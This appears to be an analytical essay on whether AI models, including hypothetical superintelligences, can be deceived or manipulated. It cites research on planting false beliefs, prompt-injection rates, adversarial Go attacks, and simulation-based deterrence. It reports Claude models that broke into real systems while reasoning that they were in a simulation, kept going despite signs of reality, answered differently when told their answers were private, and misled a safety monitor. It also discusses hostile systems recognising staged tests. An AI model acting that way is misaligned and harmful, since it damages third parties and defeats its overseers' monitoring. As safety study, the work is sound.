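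Stating a false claim in the prompt had a much shallower effect. The model would use the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to strengthen the effect by training a small model on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by a labeled statement of the claim. They then gave the model new claims under the same label. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it acted on the claim without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The beliefs were still weaker under challenge than those planted one at a time.

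The original model scored so low partly because, when it went along with a claim, it almost always attributed the claim to the prompt. An ideal reasoner would also keep track of where a claim came from. The training taught the model to treat claims from the prompt as prior knowledge.

Beliefs planted in a model during training resemble the false memory that the guardians of Shangri-La gave their traveler. The model that programs an oven for 450°F may be reasoning correctly from what it learned in training, in which case the fault lies in its prior. That would explain why further reasoning did so little to correct it. A recipe from a source the developers didn't control would help if the model gave it enough weight.

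### Told that the world was a simulation

In 2026 a false statement in the prompt led AI models to break into real computer systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment in September of four such incidents involving its models, all during security exercises. In these exercises, a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The prompts said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. Nobody intended to deceive the models, so in this report's terms they were misled rather than deceived.

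In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic first described three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At that time, the company thought the cases were closer to operational failures and that the models had believed their targets were simulated. The September assessment found that the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated.

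Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the output was real in about 1% of its actions. It had described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

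A good Bayesian would show some of this gap. The model in the incident had been told that everything was simulated, and the copies had not. Suppose the statement justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each sign of reality was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would then make the real internet more likely than not, and the model took almost 1,900 actions. But no number of signs would count against a perfect copy of the internet, just as none counts against Descartes's demon. Another of Anthropic's models spent a long time testing its surroundings and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Its mistake may have been assigning much too high a prior to such an elaborate simulation.

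Other findings are harder to explain by the prior. Anthropic paused the record at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. About 180 actions later, only about 15% did, although it had continued to see signs that the systems were real. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when it was told that its answer would stay private. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, though it had learned nothing new about the target. If these answers were honest reports, they show errors of inference.

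The model's actions depended even less on the evidence. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but 40% of the time three turns later. A more accurate belief alone would not have prevented the harm, because the model was willing to continue when it thought the target might be real.

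The model's explanations could also mislead others. Anthropic tested a new monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed this incident because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its newer successors, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, still did so about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

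### Opponents who look for a weakness

AI agents that buy, sell or read messages for someone will often meet people who want to fool them. Microsoft researchers studied this in 2025 with a simulation called Magentic Marketplace, in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented businesses. Some of the businesses tried to manipulate the shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the manipulators under the strongest attacks, in which businesses planted instructions in the text the agents read. Many agents also tended to accept the first reasonable offer without comparing others, which gave fast sellers an advantage over better ones even when nobody lied.

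A planted instruction works if the agent mistakes a stranger's words for those of the person it serves, which is an error of inference about the message's source. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that about 5% of single attempts of this kind succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest model, in a test developed with a security company. When the attacker could make ten attempts, at least one succeeded about a third of the time. A low failure rate per attempt therefore gives little protection to an agent that reads many messages from people who can keep trying.

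That year Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and even free goods, and the shop lost money. When one employee questioned the discount for staff, who made up nearly all the customers, the model announced that it would end such discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It evidently had the facts it needed. The customers had steered it by appealing to its readiness to please, mostly without giving it a false belief. A second trial with newer models went better, though employees could still talk them into bad deals.

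KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, is the clearest example of a highly skilled system with an exploitable weakness. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could defeat it. It won by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. Strong human players could learn the method and use it without a computer's help.

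Both players in Go see the whole board and know the rules, and the best move follows from these by logic alone. KataGo had all the evidence it needed and received no false testimony, so its losses were purely errors of inference, which a logically omniscient player could not have made.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on the kind of positions that had defeated it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested that defense and two others, one that trained the program against a succession of new attackers and one that used a different type of neural network. Some of the defenses stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against each defended program won roughly 80% to 90% of their games.

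## Whether a superintelligent system would be hard to manipulate

KataGo is superhuman at only one game. Many people expect a *superintelligent* system, one that outperforms people at every kind of thinking, to be much harder to trick. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say so in *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some AI researchers had suggested training a dangerous system in a series of ever larger simulations, so that it would never be sure it had reached the real world and would keep behaving well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the system would know, because "Smart AIs spot lies". Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, similarly holds that a system that was "efficient" relative to human civilization could anticipate any tactic a human has thought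 of.

Neither article sets out the whole argument, but it seems to go like this:

1. A superintelligent system would reason almost ideally, or at least so well that people couldn't predict its errors.
2. People therefore couldn't predictably lead it to a false belief.
3. So they couldn't manipulate it.

### Epistemic efficiency

Yudkowsky defines the key term in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". It is *epistemically* efficient if you can't predict the direction in which its estimates are wrong. It is *instrumentally* efficient if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as the best one you can think of. We can write the epistemic condition as

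E(X | the agent's estimate of X is x, and everything the observer knows) = x

where E is the observer's expectation. An observer who hears the agent's estimate should therefore simply adopt it. This resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, with another agent's opinion in place of one's own future opinion.

Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but we shouldn't expect to be able to predict that its guess will be 10% too high. If we could work that out, so could the superintelligence, and it would correct its guess. He compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which may turn out to be badly wrong even though hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move.

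An agent can be efficient relative to one person but not another. Yudkowsky says most of us should regard a modern chess program as efficient, and assume that any move that looks like a mistake to us is better than we think. A grandmaster with hours to study the position need not assume this.

Efficiency also doesn't limit how large an agent's errors are. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides the errors of AI systems into two parts:

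error = bias² + variance

Suppose one system's estimates are always 10 too high, and another's are 10 too high or 10 too low at random. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first system's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. An observer can correct the first system's estimates by subtracting 10, but can't predict the direction of the second system's next error. Only the first system clearly fails Yudkowsky's test. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that in one artificial environment, variance increasingly outweighed bias as models grew larger.

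An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need to predict a system's errors, however, as the repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

### Superhuman skill without efficiency

A reader of the Arbital article offered a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. If people could predict an error in its estimates, the superintelligence could predict it too, because predicting such errors is a task and a superintelligence is better than people at every task. It would then correct the error.

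This is a good argument about a system that really is better than people at everything, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a very capable system that someone might build would fit that description. KataGo shows that a program can play superhuman Go without being efficient at Go, although a defender of the concept claimed in the same discussion that the equivalent was impossible for chess. KataGo overrates the safety of its stones when they form a certain kind of ring, so a person who knows this can look at the board and predict the direction of its error.

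Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to be one of the easier domains in which to make an AI system robust. The best programs play far better than people, an attacker has few possible moves, and the programs are already trained to play against an opponent. Giving KataGo more time to search helped, but a version trained against the known attacks still lost 56% of its games to a new attacker, even when it examined about a thousand times as many positions as it needs for superhuman play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program whose only opponent plays the way it does may never encounter the positions it handles badly.

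A superintelligent system might still avoid being exploited the way KataGo was. The attackers practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats. A general system could notice that it kept losing in the same way, or read about the trick. It could also make practice harder by preventing opponents from getting a copy of it, though its developers would presumably have one.

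The attack on KataGo also shows that efficiency can be temporary. Wang and colleagues needed a computer to find the attack, but people can use it without one. A system might be efficient relative to people working alone but not relative to people helped by other AI systems, and it might lose its efficiency relative to people working alone once somebody published a trick.

Richard Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* makes a more basic objection to the first premise. Ngo doubts that we can learn much about real minds, however intelligent, from the ideal reasoner. He compares it to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up the best response to every possible series of inputs in a gigantic table. Blockhead would behave like a superintelligence, but we would learn nothing from it about how a superintelligence thinks. In Ngo's view, an ideal Bayesian that runs every possible universe and discards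 those that don't fit its observations isn't thinking in any ordinary sense either.

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo adds that Bayesian reasoning covers only the special case where we already have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true, whereas most of the work in science is constructing the hypotheses. One reader replied that a Bayesian can evaluate claims within a large and complicated model of the world, so the theory doesn't prevent good model building, even if it does little to help.

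Ngo's objection counts against the claim that a superintelligent system would reason almost ideally, but much less against the claim that it would be efficient, which requires only that its models predict at least as well as ours. A reader of *Against strong bayesianism* compared the ideal reasoner to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine that no real engine can outperform. The comparison suggests that a real system may lack the flawless inference that protects the ideal reasoner, but would share its weaknesses if it had the same evidence, since they come mostly from missing evidence.

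Another critic on Arbital pointed out that many of the safety problems discussed there are hard because the systems are not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behavior. A system might be far better than us at physics and still be mediocre at detecting lies. The defender of efficiency agreed that people often assume efficiency when a much weaker assumption would support their conclusion, but thought efficiency was "extremely plausible" for a system with enough cognitive power.

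### What the deceiver knows

Even if the first premise is true, the second doesn't follow. Yudkowsky argues for efficiency on the grounds that a superintelligence can follow any line of thought we can, but we may be able to observe something it can't. The enemy, who has seen that the bridge is closed, can predict that the reasoner's credence of 0.77 in "open" is too high. The reasoner is therefore efficient relative to a traveler who knows only what it knows, but not relative to the enemy. The comparison with share prices has the same exception. Yudkowsky dismisses secret methods of predicting prices from *public* information, but a director who has seen next week's announcement may well know which way the price will move. Liars always have private information too, because they know that they are lying.

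The simple poker game shows that intelligence can be of little help against private information. The player bets $100 into a pot of $100 with every strong hand and half of the weak ones. If the opponent always folds to a bet, the player wins the pot in 75 hands out of 100. If the opponent always calls, the player wins $200 in 50 hands and loses $100 in 25. Either way, the player wins an average of $75 a hand, compared with $50 without betting. A superintelligent opponent that can't tell which bets are bluffs can't lower that average by any combination of folding and calling.

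The system might be able to tell from the player's face or voice whether the player is bluffing. Suppose it notices a clue that points to the truth only 60% of the time. If it calls when the clue suggests a bluff and folds otherwise, the player's average falls from $75 to $65. As the clues improved, bluffing would soon stop being worthwhile.

There are limits to how well anyone can read people, though. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits prediction because small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than guesses based on past climate records. If an uncertainty doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gives only about ten more days of useful forecasts. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain likely makes some important human behavior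 impossible to predict. They conclude that this might make people harder to manipulate, but it could equally help people hide an intention from a superintelligence. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much chaos in single neurons affects what a person does. Even without chaos in the brain, a bluffer can be unpredictable by letting a hidden coin toss decide when to bluff.

Developers have much more power over a system than a poker player has over an opponent. As Lukas Finnveden writes in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, AI systems are in a "very vulnerable epistemic position" because people control much of what they remember and perceive. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that developers have, in one way or another, selected all the information a model has ever seen. Developers can therefore influence a system's prior as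 well as its evidence.

This power has limits too, because a model needs a decent understanding of the world to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons why a superintelligent system would recognize the real world. First, the real world is large enough to explain where the system came from, and contains far more computing power than the system needs to run. Second, it responds convincingly to superhuman actions. If the system made a brilliant trade on the stock market, for instance, a billion trades by ordinary people might follow within a day, which developers would find very hard to fake. Third, the real world's laws of physics are simple, whereas simulated worlds tend to look like video games with an AI attached.

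These are good reasons to doubt that developers could pass off a simulation as the real world to a system that was free to explore it. They apply less well to a system that sees only what its developers show it, since it can't watch the stock market unless they let it. They also concern only the world as a whole. A system can't tell from the size of the universe whether a particular email is genuine, and most people who want to deceive a system would need only a lie of that smaller kind.

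### Incentives without false beliefs

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a system with no false beliefs cannot be manipulated. The prosecutor steered a judge who fully understood his methods but did not know which defendants were guilty. A sender can also steer a system by changing which actions are in its interest.

David Matolcsi suggests an extreme version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and later has the resources of many galaxies. Humanity could then run many convincing simulations of societies about to build a superintelligence. Whenever an AI in one of these simulations took over but left the simulated humans alive, the simulators would reward it with ten real planets. A hostile AI in the real world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

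Suppose that it cares only about how many planets it gets, and that sparing humanity would cost it one. If p is its credence that it is in such a simulation, it should spare us when

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The plan doesn't require the AI to believe anything false. If most AIs in its position really were in simulations, it would be right to think that it probably was too.

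To stop the AI from simply finding out whether it is in a simulation, Matolcsi adds a rule that it gets the reward only if it permanently commits itself to leaving humans alone before it investigates. An AI that investigates first therefore can't gain anything from the plan. If p is one half, committing at once is worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5, or 4.5 planets more than ignoring humanity, so an ideal reasoner may rationally choose not to investigate before committing.

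Whether this would work depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose that 1% of civilizations like ours succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their goals, and that an AI considers itself equally likely to be in any of the real or simulated ones. Each successful civilization would then need to run only about ten simulations to bring p to 9%. But Soares, in comments that Matolcsi quotes, suggested for the sake of argument that our chance of success might be as low as that of 75 coin tosses all landing heads. To reach the same p, each successful civilization would then have to run nearly 4 × 10²¹ simulations, and give ten planets to every AI in them that behaved well. Yudkowsky and Soares also see no reason why simulators should favor AIs that treat humans kindly, since other simulators might want the opposite. Matolcsi replies that descendants of a species like ours are the most likely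 to simulate this moment in history. He concedes that the AI might find too many other possible simulators to care about any of them, or might dismiss the idea and take our planet.

Ordinary incentives can steer an AI agent without giving it any false beliefs. For example, a business can offer an AI purchasing agent a real discount that expires in an hour. If comparing other offers would take two hours, the agent may buy without checking them. Some people would call this a sales tactic rather than manipulation, but it still steers the agent.

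### How such a system could defend itself

A superintelligent system could check what people told it against evidence they didn't control, and it would probably be very good at finding such evidence. Most large events leave many traces. Suppose one leaves fifty, and a deceiver has a 90% chance of faking each trace, independently of the others. The chance of faking all fifty is about 0.5%. A system that compared the traces would probably find at least one inconsistency, and could then begin to doubt the rest.

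The system could also consider what each sender wanted, and work out what a propagandist had left out or what a seller's silence meant. When it could not prove a claim, it could risk only a little at first, or wait. It might do all this in seconds, so the time needed to check a story would limit it much less than it limits people.

Together, these defenses make it plausible that such a system, once free to investigate, would be very hard to fool about anything large and public. But each defense depends on something a deceiver may be able to take away. Checking requires a source the deceiver doesn't control, demanding proof works only if an honest sender could provide it, and waiting doesn't help when the decision is urgent. Caution also gives an enemy another way to steer the system. In the earlier example, an enemy who wants to keep travelers off the bridge only has to make messengers seem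 so unreliable that nobody listens to them. The reasoner would then take the ford, worth 20, and give up an expected 40.

### If such systems really are hard to fool

If superintelligent systems can spot lies, they will be harder to misuse by trickery. A criminal who pretended to be a vaccine researcher would do no better than one who admitted the truth. This wouldn't protect anyone from a system's legitimate owner, who may not need to trick it. The ability to spot lies would also weaken one safeguard against misuse. Finnveden notes that developers might train models on false information about building dangerous weapons, so that the models can't help anyone build them, but a system that could recognize the falsehoods might work out the truth.

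Staged tests, which give a model an apparent chance to misbehave, would reveal less about a system that could recognize them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which reported that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is hostile, and that a hostile system behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If a hostile system has an independent 50% chance of recognizing each test, ten good results lower the developer's estimate to about 0.01%. If the chance is 99%, they lower it only to about 9%. If a hostile system recognizes every test, the estimate stays at 10%.

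Tests can stop a hostile system from misbehaving even if they reveal nothing about its aims. Suppose the system would gain 1 by misbehaving in a real situation and lose 9 by misbehaving in a test. It will then misbehave only if it is more than 90% sure that the situation is real. If a fifth of such opportunities are staged and it can't tell which, it will behave well every time. Finnveden thinks developers could keep most of the benefit of deception by telling a system that some of what it has seen is false, without saying which parts. This could work on an ideal reasoner, because its uncertainty would be justified. A system that could recognize every test would also know which parts were false.

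A system that is hard to fool won't necessarily believe honest assurances. A developer might want to pay a system to reveal that its goals differ from the developer's, which would only work if the system believed that the payment was real. A system that could tell truth from lies would believe an honest offer. But a system can also be hard to fool because it distrusts everything, and it has good reason to, since developers often test models with invented stories. Suppose that developers have staged 999 fake offers for every real one. A system that can't distinguish them should give a new offer a 0.1% chance of being real, and will probably ignore it even if it is real and would benefit both sides.

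Finnveden therefore proposes that each AI company choose a special string of text and never lie to its models when that string is present. Forethought has drafted such a policy, in which the company puts marks around statements it guarantees to be true. The company would remove the marks from anything users wrote, log each use of them, and publish regular reports on whether it had kept its word. If every real offer carried the marks and only one fake in 10,000 did, seeing them would raise the system's credence that an offer was real from 0.1% to about 91%.

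The system would still have to believe that the policy was genuine. A digital signature may not be enough, because Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check one without external tools, which the developers could tamper with. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion about the policy will convince future models, since they may be able to tell real online conversations from invented ones. If so, the systems that are hardest to deceive would also have the most reason to believe a company's promises. Finnveden also suggests promising to compensate AI systems for harm they suffer by helping people, especially if someone misled them. A system would then risk less by acting on an offer it wasn't sure about, provided it believed the promise of compensation.
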